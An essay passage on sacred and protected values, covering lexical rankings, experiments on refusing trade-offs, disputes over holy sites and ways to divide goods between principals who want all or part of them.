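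Gill and colleagues also mention an experiment with gambles by Ilyana Kuziemko and others. Participants received different sums of money at random, and those at or near the bottom of the ranking were more willing to gamble than the rest. This is consistent with a strong dislike of being last, since someone already in last place cannot fall any lower. People who start with equal shares are in a different position, because a winner-take-all lottery would put almost all of them at the bottom.

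## What refusing trade-offs does to the value of a share

People often refuse to sell a thing but would still much rather keep part of it than lose it all. Sacred values are therefore not necessarily all-or-nothing, though they can look like the most extreme case because someone who would refuse any payment for a holy city seems unlikely to settle for half of it.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one to which a moral community gives "infinite or transcendental significance". Members are therefore forbidden to compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. The examples include secular values, such as racial equality for social democrats and individual autonomy for radical libertarians. The paper argues that even making the comparison does damage, so a mother who works out a price for her child has already failed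 as a mother, even if she never sells. It also warns that a community's declared policy may differ from what its members choose.

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) define protected values as those that people resist trading off against others, especially economic ones. They trace this resistance to rules about actions. People care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. *Attending to Moral Values* (Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues) describes the usual test. Researchers name a harm, such as cutting down old-growth forest, and ask whether the respondent does not oppose it, would accept it for great enough benefits, or would reject it however great the benefits. Anyone who gives the last answer counts as holding a protected value.

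Tetlock and colleagues base their definition on the community, and Baron and Spranca base theirs on the individual's rules, but both definitions concern exchange. Neither determines how much half a forest is worth to someone who would never sell any of it.

### Refusing to sell and needing the whole

The table gives an example of each combination.

| | A part keeps much of its value | A part is nearly worthless |
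|---|---|---|
| The holder would exchange it for money | A farmer's fields | A stadium site, to a developer who needs every plot |
| The holder would not exchange it for money | An old forest, to a conservationist who wants to save as much as she can | A shrine, to a believer who thinks a rival's presence in any corner defiles all of it |

The developer has an all-or-nothing value, but anyone with enough money can buy her out. The conservationist would refuse any sum for the forest, yet she may value each acre equally, or care most about saving the first few. In either case, she would find half the forest for certain at least as good as a coin toss for all of it. She can refuse money and still agree to divide the forest, because dividing it involves no money. The believer is the hardest to satisfy, since he will accept neither a share nor a payment.

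People who refuse to trade off a value can still care how much of the thing they value is saved. Baron and Spranca predict that people with protected values will also tend to be insensitive to quantity. Iliev and colleagues give the example of an environmentalist who thinks that clearing one acre of old forest is no less wrong than clearing five. If she also thought that losing one of the five acres was as bad as losing them all, the remaining four would be worth nothing to her, but her judgement is about the wrongness of the act. Similarly, a person can think that burning one painting is as wrong as burning five and still run into the fire to save the other four.

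### Four readings of one prohibition

Suppose a principal believes that old forest must never be cut down, and her rival would cut down every tree on his share. How large a share she needs depends on what she means by that rule.

She may mean "I must not fell it". A small share then satisfies her completely, provided she can earn a living there without logging. Winning everything would not help her obey the rule any better, while losing a lottery might leave her working for a logging company. As far as this rule goes, she should prefer the split to the lottery.

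If she means "there should be as little felling as possible", each acre saved counts the same, and her value is linear, like that of the abolitionist who counts each person freed. Unlike the rule-follower, she may cause some losses herself to prevent more. Iliev and colleagues describe a puzzle in which opening a dam would wipe out two species of fish but save twenty others downstream. Someone who wants as few extinctions as possible would open the dam, while someone whose rule is never to cause an extinction would leave it shut, as some people with protected values say they would.

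If she means "there must be no felling anywhere", she gains nothing from protecting only her own share while her rival goes on felling. A rule that binds everyone would serve her better than more land, as it would anyone who objects to what others do with their shares. A rival who only wants open ground to farm loses little by accepting that rule.

Or she may mean "the forest always comes first". This is a lexical ranking. She compares two options by the forest alone, and considers money only if the forest does equally well in both. The ranking doesn't determine how much she values saving half the forest compared with saving all of it. She may value every acre equally, or she may care only about saving every tree.

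### Why a lexical ranking has no ordinary utility function

Suppose there is a single forest, which either survives or doesn't, and the principal ranks three outcomes in this order:

1. The forest survives and she has £1 million.
2. The forest survives and she has nothing.
3. The forest is destroyed and she has £1 billion.

To measure the utility of the second outcome, the von Neumann–Morgenstern method requires a gamble that she considers exactly as good, with probability q of the first outcome and 1 − q of the third. If q is below 1, the gamble puts the forest at risk, so she refuses it. If q equals 1, she is certain to get the first outcome, which she prefers to the second. No value of q makes her indifferent. On a scale where the third outcome has utility 0 and the first has utility 1, the second would need a utility below 1 but above every number below 1, and no such real number exists.

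Her ranking therefore violates the continuity axiom. Giving the forest a very large weight in a utility function does not capture this ranking. Suppose her utility were £1 billion multiplied by the forest's chance of survival, plus her money. She would then accept an extra one-in-a-million risk to the forest for anything over £1,000, and a larger weight would only raise that price. A principal with a true lexical ranking would not accept the risk for any sum, and would give up everything she owns to raise the forest's chance of survival by one in a billion.

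Even without gambles, no utility function can represent a refusal to trade forest for money if the area of forest can vary continuously from 0 to 1. For every area, the function would need a gap between the utility of having that area with no money and the utility of having it with £1 million, and no two gaps could overlap. Each gap would contain at least one fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the areas cannot all have their own gap.

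A lexical ranking is different from infinite utility in the ordinary sense, although people often describe such values as infinite. If saving the forest were worth infinity, a 1% chance of saving it would be worth as much as a 99% chance, because both products are infinite. The lexical principal strongly prefers the 99% chance. Durham and Pruss, in *How Infinitely Valuable Could a Person Be?*, propose modelling the extreme value of human beings with hyperreal numbers, a system that contains infinite numbers of different sizes. If H is an infinite hyperreal number, 0.99 × H exceeds 0.01 × H by more than the value of any sum of money. A lexical ranking can therefore have a utility function, though not a real-valued one.

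Few people can live by such a ranking. Iliev and colleagues report Baron and Spranca's objection that anyone with an infinitely important value should spend all their time and money on it. A parent who ranked any gain in her child's safety above everything else would have to break into a closed chemist's for a thermometer if that made the child even slightly safer. Someone with two such values might be unable to choose when they conflicted. A rule such as "never sell the forest" is far easier to live by, because a person can obey it completely and still pursue other things.

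A very large finite weight would explain most of the same behaviour as a lexical ranking. If a person ignores differences in risk smaller than one in a million, giving one value a little more than a million times the weight of everything else combined would lead her to the same choices as ranking it lexically first.

Putting one thing first can make a split easier to agree on. Suppose the forest covers 30% of the land and the rival is a farmer with linear values who doesn't care which land he gets. A coin toss for all the land gives the principal an even chance of getting the forest and gives the farmer 50% of the land on average. If the principal takes the forest and the farmer takes the other 70%, both do better. A principal with k = 2 who didn't especially value the forest would have accepted no less than 70.7% of the land in place of the coin toss. Two principals who put different things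 first can often both be satisfied, so the serious conflicts arise when they put the same thing first and want incompatible things done with it.

### "Not in my name"

A principal who only wants to avoid breaking a rule herself, such as never felling an old tree, is easy to satisfy if she acts only for herself. But if one AI system farms and builds for a hundred people, she may feel that she takes part in everything it does, so that it breaks her rule on her behalf each time it fells an old tree for somebody else. A demand that she could have met on 1% of the land then applies to all of the system's actions.

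Baron and Spranca emphasize participation, which suggests that this could be common, and there are precedents. In the 1750s some Pennsylvania Quakers refused to pay a tax because it would fund a war. They would not have fought themselves, but they thought paying made them party to the fighting. Since the late 1970s the US Congress has barred federal money from paying for most abortions, without making abortion illegal. That meets the objection of taxpayers who don't want to contribute, but it doesn't satisfy people who want no abortions at all. Critics also object that it leaves poor women unable to pay for abortions.

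Such demands can also add up. One principal may forbid the system to raise pigs, another to lend at interest and a third to work on the Sabbath. Each ban alone might affect the others little, but a system that obeyed a hundred of them could do much less for anyone. Giving each principal a separate agent, or treating each action as belonging only to whoever asked for it, would limit each ban to the share of the person who wants it. Neither approach would help someone who believes that agreeing to build the shared system made her responsible for all its uses.

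### Why holy places resist division

In *What Is Sacred Space?* (2021), the political scientist Ron Hassner explains why believers do not treat a holy place like other land. Following the scholar of religion Mircea Eliade, he argues that they go there to communicate with the divine, to receive blessings such as healing, and to see the order of the universe reflected in the place. For them it is a centre of the world, so another plot of the same size cannot replace it. Because closeness to the divine brings a risk of desecration, the community marks an exact boundary, decides who may cross it and regulates what they do inside. When two faiths claim the same ground, one faith's worship can break the other's rules.

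Jews believe the rock at the centre of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem is the foundation stone of the world and the site of their ancient Temple. Muslims, who call the compound the Haram al-Sharif, believe that Muhammad prayed on the same rock and ascended from it to heaven. Both faiths have other places of worship, but Hassner argues that these only echo the original. Believers are more willing to fight for a site the more central it is to them.

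Breger (2021) describes an all-or-nothing attitude among many on both sides, who hold that anyone without absolute control of the Temple Mount has nothing. Some believers feel that it loses its sacredness if an outsider even sets foot on it. At the Camp David summit in 2000, the proposals included Palestinian sovereignty with a place for Jewish prayer, suspending the question of sovereignty indefinitely, and assigning sovereignty to God while the two parties shared management. The summit ended without agreement. Lehrs (2019), in a survey of twenty years of negotiations over Jerusalem, uses "The Temple Mount is the lock and we do not have a key" as the heading for his account of the following months.

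In 1992 a Hindu crowd destroyed a mosque at Ayodhya in India, on a site that many Hindus believe is the birthplace of the god Ram. In 2010 the Allahabad High Court divided the site, which covers less than three acres, among two Hindu parties and a Muslim one, and all three appealed. In 2019 the Supreme Court gave the whole site to the Hindus and awarded the Muslims five acres elsewhere. The appeals fit Hassner's view, although a claimant with linear values who expected to win would also have appealed.

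*Holy Places*, Hassner's summary of his own work, concludes pessimistically that rival faiths coexist only at small folk shrines, where coexistence matters least. The Cave of the Patriarchs in Hebron, sacred to both Jews and Muslims, is a partial exception. Since 1994, when a Jewish settler killed 29 Muslims at prayer there, the two faiths have used separate parts of the building, and each has the whole building to itself on ten days a year. But the Israeli authorities imposed this arrangement, and soldiers guard it.

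### How much of the land is indivisible

Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, agrees that shrines, cemeteries and ritual objects mostly cannot be divided, but argues that scholars wrongly extend this to whole territories. Unlike a shrine, which has a clear boundary, a sacred land is largely an abstract idea whose borders need not match those of any actual territory, so believers can keep the idea intact while the territory shrinks. From 1972 successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet Israel transferred governance there in 1993 and removed its settlers in 2005. Governments may not speak for the most devout, though, and many settlers had to be carried out by force. Even if the Temple Mount is indivisible, it covers only about 15 hectares, and the parties could still divide the rest of the land.

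Believers can more easily let others run a holy place if they honour it by staying off it. Jewish law places more prohibitions on holier sites, according to the Shalom Hartman Institute's *Keeping God on the Temple Mount*. After Israel captured the Mount in 1967, leading rabbis told Jews not to enter it, in case they stepped on the site of the Temple's innermost sanctuary. Israel controlled security but left daily administration to a Muslim religious trust, and non-Muslims could visit but not pray. Hassner lists Jerusalem in 1967 among the more successful compromises. The arrangement has since come under strain, partly because more Jews now want to pray there.

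### Drawing lots for something sacred

Money cannot settle a dispute over a sacred site if neither side will accept it, which removes one of the remedies that Fearon suggested for indivisible objects. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the parties can still do better than fight. Suppose two sides are equally likely to win a war over an indivisible site, and the war would destroy a fifth of the site's value. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. If they toss a coin for the site instead, each gets 0.5. The same reasoning applies whatever the odds and however much either side likes risk, because a lottery with the same odds as the war gives each side the same chance of winning without the destruction.

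Powell concludes that the real obstacle is commitment. Drawing lots helps only if the loser honours the result, just as arbitration saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the losing party cannot then go to court. Sacred values make commitment harder, because a believer who thinks that abandoning the shrine is a sin cannot easily promise to abandon it if he loses, and his rival has good reason to doubt such a promise.

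Someone who refuses to trade a shrine for money may also refuse to stake it on a coin toss, because he regards consenting to the toss as a betrayal whoever wins. A voter might likewise think it wrong to enter a lottery that could give her opponents everything. Tetlock and colleagues argue that merely contemplating a forbidden exchange can make people feel contaminated. They studied exchanges for money and similar breaches of taboo, not lotteries, but the same objection might well extend to a coin toss.

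Suppose a man values keeping a whole shrine at 1 and losing it at 0, and has an even chance of keeping it whether he fights a war or agrees to a draw. If he objects to the draw itself, and this lowers its value to him by g, the draw is worth 0.5 − g. War destroys a fifth of what he wants, so fighting is worth 0.4, provided he sees no betrayal in it. He would therefore rather fight if g is more than 0.1, and would rather lose the shrine than take part in the draw if g is more than 0.5. Even if his value over shares is as convex as possible, so that a 99% share is worth nothing to him, he may still reject a lottery. The comparison between a split and a lottery assumes that people judge a lottery only by what they might win or lose in it, but he also objects to taking part.

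People can settle a sacred matter by drawing lots without insulting what they hold sacred. In the Book of Joshua the tribes of Israel divide the promised land by lot, and the Coptic Church chooses its pope by having a blindfolded boy draw one of three names from a chalice. The participants in both cases take the result as God's decision, so they don't see the draw as gambling with something holy. But they share a God, and every tribe that drew lots under Joshua received some land. To settle a claim to a holy place by lot, two rival faiths would both have to accept the draw as God's decision, and one of them would have to accept that God had given its holiest place to the other.

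## Experiments on whether sacred values are absolute

A person with an absolute value would refuse every trade, however large the payment and however small or unlikely the harm. Since the 1990s psychologists have tested these refusals by raising the payment, shrinking the harm and asking people to reconsider. In questionnaires about imaginary cases, many people stopped refusing. But when researchers offered Israelis and Palestinians extra benefits for concessions in their own conflict, those who considered the issue sacred became angrier.

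### Anger at naming a price

Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups that ranged from libertarians to Marxists, and asked them to judge fourteen transactions. Five were ordinary purchases, such as a house or a doctor's services. The other nine were deals that Americans could not legally make, such as buying votes, organs for transplant or the right to adopt an orphan. A seven-point outrage scale combined the students' anger, their harsh judgements of anyone who would permit the deal, and their wish to punish such people. The forbidden deals averaged 4.48 and the ordinary ones 2.68. The forbidden deals hardly annoyed the libertarians, though only twelve libertarians took part.

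The researchers also asked how willing the students were to volunteer against a proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives averaged about 5.6 out of 7 if they had already read about the forbidden deals and about 4.4 if they had not. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, because people who have merely thought about a forbidden trade seem to want to prove their loyalty afterwards. They admit that reading about the deals may also have persuaded students that the threat was real.

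In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Outrage averaged 5.41 when he chose the equipment and salaries and 2.45 when he saved the boy. It was also higher when he had thought for a long time (4.48) than when he had decided quickly (3.23). In other versions of the story, where Robert had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver, outrage was lower after long thought (3.18) than after a quick decision (4.37).

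If people condemn even hesitation over a price, anyone who has to answer in front of others has a reason to refuse at once, so a public refusal is weak evidence of what someone would accept in private. In the story of the two boys, outrage was moderate whichever boy Robert saved. People who would not put a price on a life could therefore still accept a partial outcome, the rescue of one boy out of two, when he could not save both.

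Refusing a trade-off can also feel easy. Researchers at the University of Zurich asked 84 students to imagine three kinds of choice and rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 7. Choices between a sacred value and an ordinary one averaged 2.3. One of these was between protecting a village from floods and improving the look of its square, and the other was a similar choice about safety at work. A choice between a higher salary and longer holidays averaged 2.9. Choices between two sacred values, such as flood protection and training for unemployed teenagers, averaged 5.3. The order was the same in a second experiment with 130 students. The researchers suggest that people use a sacred value as a rule of thumb, which lets them decide without weighing the options. But a village that floods needs protection far more than a prettier square, so someone who weighed the options would find that choice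 easy too.

Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, gave 248 people recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon a set of proposals, most of them potentially taboo. One was to log old trees in a national park to harvest microbes that might lead to a drug for multiple sclerosis. They asked respondents for the smallest yearly saving in taxes and insurance that would win their approval. They concluded that the answers, even those given in dollars, are better understood as attitudes than as valuations, and that refusals come mainly from feeling. On this view, someone who names an absurd price or says that no sum would be enough is expressing strong disapproval.

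### What happens when the harm shrinks

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, ran seven small experiments to test how firmly people hold such values. In one, they asked fifty students in Philadelphia whether each of thirteen acts could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The students answered "never" in 57% of cases. The share ranged from 28% for eating tuna when the fishing kills many dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its rubbish in a river.

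The interviewer then asked the students to imagine benefits that would justify the acts they had ruled out. They could do so for about half of the acts, but they withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers. In a later experiment, some participants wrote down possible exceptions for half of the issues. Absolute answers on those issues fell from 48% to 34%, while on the other issues they stayed at about 46%. Most of the exceptions were trades between things of the same kind, such as one species for several others, and a person can allow such a trade and still refuse to trade a species for money.

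The same experiment measured how much harm people would do to prevent a greater harm. In one question, a logging company would spare 1,000 square miles of old forest in exchange for 100 square miles of a national park. Across eight such questions, people would on average act only if they did less than about half the harm they prevented, and those who gave more absolute answers set a lower limit. Someone who only wanted to minimize destruction would give up 999 square miles to save 1,000. Many of these people were therefore at least partly following a rule about their own actions.

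Baron and Leshner also tested whether people stick to absolute answers when the harm is very unlikely. Forty-nine people played a regulator deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. The wheat might, for example, make farming cheaper or halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries, but it might also kill one in a million of the people who ate it or wipe out a wild plant. For each combination of benefit and harm, participants said whether any risk was acceptable and whether they would approve the wheat at various probabilities. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain.

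| Chance of the harm | Approval by people who had not ruled out all harm | Approval by people who had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Someone who ranked avoiding the harm above everything else would refuse at every level of risk. In 43% of cases, people who had ruled out all harm accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of it, so they did not apply the position they had stated. In the other 57% they still refused, although most people ignore a risk that small when they cross a road. Some of those refusals may reflect a dislike of genetic engineering, since even people who had not ruled out all harm withheld approval 14% of the time.

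People who accepted the tiny risk may have treated it as zero. To check this, Baron and Leshner varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. Fifty-two people considered ten harms, such as the decay of a painting in an important museum or the clear-cutting of a square mile of old forest, with 1, 5, 25 or 125 instances of each. People who had said that only zero risk was acceptable became less willing to accept a risk as the number of instances rose. The effect was about as strong as for issues on which they had not taken an absolute position.

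This result counts against the idea that any loss makes what remains worthless, since losing one painting would then be as bad as losing 125. It also counts against Baron and Spranca's prediction that people with protected values are insensitive to quantity. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the questionnaire did not let people rate a worse case more favourably than a milder one, so careless answers could only make them look more sensitive to the amount of harm. The order of the questions also mattered. People who stated their principles first accepted 18% of the risks to things they declared protected, while people who judged the risks first accepted 36%.

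Another experiment was closer to a choice about splitting. Participants imagined being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as the protection of endangered species or cancer surgery for the poor. When they had declared both programmes protected, they gave one priority in 53% of cases. In 35%, they preferred to cut some of each, keeping part of both programmes rather than all of one. Someone who valued both in an all-or-nothing way would never choose this, because it would make both worthless.

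### Bluffs and oversights

Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". They suggest two reasons someone might state an absolute value and later abandon it. The statement may be a bluff, since negotiators often call a demand non-negotiable to get a better price. Or it may be an oversight, as when someone agrees that all apples are red without thinking of green ones. A bluffer will give in to a good enough offer, while someone who overlooked the exceptions will change their mind when shown one. Most people in these experiments had nothing to gain by bluffing, so their changes of mind are better evidence of oversight.

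People can also come to accept a trade they would otherwise refuse if it is described differently. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) distinguishes taboo trade-offs, which exchange something sacred for something ordinary, from tragic trade-offs, which exchange one sacred thing for another. It reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as tragic or routine. In the hospital story, the million dollars would have bought better equipment, which might have saved other children. If Robert had said he was choosing between one child today and several next year, the same decision might have caused much less anger.

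Something similar can happen in war. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, examines a proposal by General George Marshall, the head of the US Army in the Second World War, to use chemical weapons. Dolan argues that a taboo on a weapon can stop constraining a decision-maker when it conflicts with another norm. For Marshall, that norm was presumably the duty to protect his own soldiers.

Bartels (2008) found that people relied more on moral rules when they judged a harmful decision on its own. When they judged two options side by side, the total harm influenced their approval, and it no longer mattered whether someone had caused the harm or allowed it. A survey that asks whether people would ever permit cutting down an old forest presents one act by itself, so the answers may reflect a moral rule and not show how people would choose between two outcomes.

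Many absolute answers held up in these experiments, so it would be too strong to conclude that few sacred values are more than posturing or mistakes. When Baron and Leshner gave participants more ways to qualify their answers, including saying that an act was wrong as a rule but had exceptions, 38% of responses were still that no situation could make the act acceptable. In another experiment, people could think of a counterexample to only about a third of their absolute answers. However, participants in these studies did not have to live with the consequences of their answers.

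### Paying people to give up sacred land

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested the idea that people will give up supposedly sacred values if offered enough in return. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with the Islamist movements Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the respondents opposed the compromises they were asked about. The researchers classed respondents as absolutists if they said their people should never make the compromise, no matter how great the benefit.

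The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the plain version, the respondent's own side made a painful compromise for peace. The sweetened version added money or another benefit. The symbolic version instead added a sacrifice by the other side of something it held sacred. The researchers designed this sacrifice to have no practical value to the respondent. The table gives four of the six deals.

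| Respondents | Compromise in every version | Added benefit | Symbolic sacrifice by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
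| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to their homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return |

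People whose opposition to the compromise was not absolute objected less when the deal included an added benefit, as an economist would expect. The benefit made absolutists object more, increasing their anger and disgust and their support for violent opposition. This pattern was the same among settlers, students and refugees.

Ginges and colleagues explain this by a rule against measuring sacred things on the same scale as ordinary benefits. A larger payment makes the measuring more obvious and so causes more outrage. If they are right, absolutists were not holding out for a larger payment, because that increased their outrage. Respondents could have exaggerated their anger to influence politicians who read such surveys, but those who had not ruled out a deal had the same reason to exaggerate, and their reactions softened.

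The backfire also conflicts with a lexical ranking. A principal who puts land above money but still values money should prefer the sweetened deal to the plain one, because it gives her the same land plus money. This holds whether the ranking is lexical or land just has a very large finite weight. No utility function over land and money alone can explain the result unless more money lowers utility. The absolutists were responding to what accepting payment would mean, as people do if their prohibition is a rule about their own conduct.

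The size of the payments does not seem to explain why they backfired. A billion dollars a year is only about $140 for each of the roughly seven million people who lived in Israel at the time, but the same payments softened the reactions of people who did not hold the land sacred. Offering a life free of violence, a large benefit, also backfired among those who did. The experiments do not rule out that an enormous payment would have worked.

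### Apologies, recognition and renunciation

The symbolic sacrifices had the opposite effect. They reduced anger or disgust among absolutist students and settlers, and refugees were less likely to say they would feel joy at hearing of a suicide attack. The odds that a student expressed intense anger and disgust fell by about half, so if one student in five had reacted that way to the plain deal, about one in nine would have done so to the symbolic one. The researchers report lower support for violence among settlers and refugees but not among students. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters, but the drop in average support was at the edge of statistical significance.

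Ginges and colleagues think such a sacrifice worked because both sides were now losing something sacred, and people care about equal losses even when the other side's loss brings them no gain. In the settlers' deal, for example, Israel would have admitted no refugees in either version. The only difference was that the Palestinians also gave up their claim. The sacrifice probably did not work by making the other side seem more trustworthy, since it did not make absolutists noticeably more confident that the two sides would carry out the deal successfully.

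Some leaders have spoken in the same terms. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could discuss negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Each man asked the other side to move first, so these may have been bargaining positions, but neither asked for money or land. *Reframing Sacred Values*, by the anthropologist Scott Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod, compares leaders' responses with those of the public. Not every leader they met was open to an exchange. *What Sustains Wars* quotes Ramadan Shallah, then head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, who told them in 2009 that he would never accept the existence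 of Israel.

### Iran's nuclear programme

Land and holy places have been sacred for centuries, but a value can become sacred much faster. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, recruited 1,418 Iranians online and asked how they felt about their country giving up its nuclear energy programme. Fourteen per cent said it should not do so no matter how great the benefits. In the basic version of a proposed deal, Iran and Israel would both surrender their nuclear facilities to the United Nations. Another version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third threatened new sanctions if Iran refused.

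People who held the programme sacred approved less of the deal when it came with money or a threat, and expected it to make Iranians angrier. The drop in approval was only just statistically significant. Money and threats made no difference to other respondents. Suspicion does not seem to explain the backfire, because the results were the same after controlling for whether people thought the deal was meant to mislead Iranians. The threat may have carried little weight because respondents inside Iran who held the programme sacred thought sanctions would hurt the countries imposing them more than they would hurt Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

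A parallel experiment with 579 Iranians asked about nuclear weapons instead of nuclear energy. Thirteen per cent held the weapons programme sacred, but neither money nor threats backfired. Dehghani and colleagues point out that the government presented its programme as purely for energy and that many religious leaders said nuclear weapons were forbidden. They conclude that a sacred value may have different effects on different issues. But that group had only 75 people, and the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant, so the backfire could be real in both cases or weak in both.

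Atran wrote on the Library of Social Science website (2018) that his work with Ginges and the psychologist Douglas Medin, which also covered Indonesians, Indians and Afghans, had found that material offers can backfire. *What Sustains Wars* also warns that trying to buy off committed extremists can backfire, but allows that groups competing for power and resources also do a lot of ordinary calculation. Because the same few researchers took part in so much of this work, a test by an independent team would add more than another survey by the same group.

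### How many people hold a value sacred

The best evidence on how common sacred values are is the proportion of each sample that gave the absolute answer.

| Who answered | What they would never accept, whatever the benefit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 535 Palestinian refugees | Giving up the right of return | About 80% or more |
| 719 Palestinian students | Giving up either the right of return or Jerusalem | 54% |
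| 601 Israeli settlers | Giving up part of the Land of Israel | 46% |
| 1,418 Iranians | Ending the nuclear energy programme | 14% |
| 579 Iranians | Ending a nuclear weapons programme | 13% |
| 50 American students | A company dumping its rubbish in a river | 90% |
| The same 50 students | Cutting down all the trees in an old forest | 58% |

None of these samples represents a whole country. Ginges and colleagues chose groups for whom the conflict mattered most, and settlers were only a small minority of Israelis. The Iranians chose to take part online, and 83% were male, most had degrees, and more than four in ten lived abroad. Of those living in Iran, 15% held the energy or weapons programme sacred, compared with 10% of those abroad. Within Iran, the share was higher in rural provinces (18%) than in areas such as Tehran (13%). An online sample of educated people could therefore understate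 how common the value was in Iran.

People across the political spectrum hold sacred values. In *Omission and Compromise*, an Italian study of taboo trade-offs, people on the left, in the centre and on the right could be equally unwilling to give up moral principles that protect individuals. They differed more over compromises on principles that bind groups together. People can hold almost anything sacred, just as they can have moral convictions about economic as well as social issues.

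A high proportion of people with sacred values does not always make a settlement harder. If nine people in ten refuse to let anyone pollute a river, the simplest solution is to ban pollution, and only the polluters lose. But many settlers and refugees hold incompatible things sacred. Even among them, the percentages show how many refuse to sell, which is only an upper limit on how many would also see almost no value in getting part of what they hold sacred.

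*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to estimate how each population valued 256 possible peace deals. Both groups preferred 55 of the deals to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement for everyone, access to holy sites for all, the release of prisoners and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. People generally valued deals with these elements more than deals that created a Palestinian state with territorial gains. Opening a holy site to everyone lets both sides use it without dividing it. Exposure to violence made agreement harder, and a deal that a group prefers overall can still be unacceptable to an absolutist minority within it.

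The researchers did not test partial versions of these terms, such as freedom of movement for only some people. Ginges and colleagues did not vary the amount of land either, since every deal included a Palestinian state on nearly all of the West Bank and Gaza. Neither team asked people to choose between a guaranteed part of something sacred and a gamble on the whole, so the results cannot distinguish absolutists who would take the gamble from those who would refuse both.

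## What can be offered to those who want the whole

A chance of the whole might satisfy an all-or-nothing principal, though no guaranteed smaller share will. If utility runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, a 1% chance of everything has a utility of 0.01 for every principal. Concave principals would trade that chance for a guaranteed share much smaller than 1%, while convex principals would want one much larger than 1%. A mixed group can therefore do better by giving its convex members chances of the whole and the rest guaranteed shares.

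### A ticket for some and a share for the rest

Suppose that 99 of 100 equal principals have k = 1/2 and the other has an all-or-nothing value. A draw gives her a 1% chance of everything, and if she loses, the 99 divide everything equally. Her expected utility is 0.01, the same as in a lottery among all hundred. Each of the others has a 99% chance of getting a ninety-ninth of everything, which is worth about 0.1005 to them, so their expected utility is about 0.0995, nearly ten times what the lottery would give them.

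If m of the hundred have all-or-nothing values and each takes a 1% chance of getting everything, the arrangement is worth √(100 − m)/100 to each of the others.

| All-or-nothing principals | Utility for each of the others | Chance that one vision rules everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.0995 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.089 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.071 | 50% |
| 90 | 0.032 | 90% |

Even with ninety ticket holders, the remaining ten do three times as well as they would in a lottery among everyone. But many people would consider the loss to those without tickets larger than these utilities suggest. With twenty ticket holders, the other eighty lose only about a tenth of what an equal split would give them, yet they face a one-in-five chance of ending up with nothing. Living under someone else's total rule may also be worse than having nothing. If it is worse by an amount h, on a scale where winning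 everything is worth 1, the twenty tickets reduce the expected utility of each of the eighty by a further 0.2 × h. Once h exceeds about 0.45, the arrangement is worse for them than having nothing. They would still prefer it to a lottery among all hundred, in which somebody else almost always ends up ruling, but they might well prefer to impose an equal split and ignore the twenty.

The arrangement doesn't require anyone to find out what other people really value. Each principal chooses between a 1% ticket and an equal part of whatever the ticket holders don't win. Someone with k = 1/2 who pretended to be a fanatic by taking the ticket would get 0.01 instead of almost 0.1. Someone with k = 2 would get 0.01 from the ticket and about 0.0001 from the share, so she has no reason to choose the share.

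People who need only a certain threshold amount can be offered a lottery for a prize smaller than the whole. Suppose five groups each need 5% of a territory for a viable homeland, but each is entitled to only 1%. They can pool their entitlements and draw lots for a single homeland. Each group then has a 20% chance of getting what it wants, and none can end up with more than 5%.

A convex principal whose value is not all-or-nothing can also agree to leave something for the losers. With k = 2, winning 99% of everything is worth about 98% as much to her as winning all of it, so she will agree to leave the other 1% if her chance of winning rises from 1% to about 1.02%. If she wins, each of the other 99 still has about a ten-thousandth of everything, which in a world of eight billion people is a community of 800,000.

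Mixtures of this kind can work even when the sum test rules out every certain split, as it did for a convex principal (k = 3) and a concave one (k = 1/2) with even chances. They could agree on a 69% chance that the convex principal gets 90% and the concave principal gets 10%, and a 31% chance that the concave principal gets everything. The convex principal's expected utility would be 0.50, the same as from a coin toss for the whole, while the concave principal's would rise from 0.50 to 0.53.

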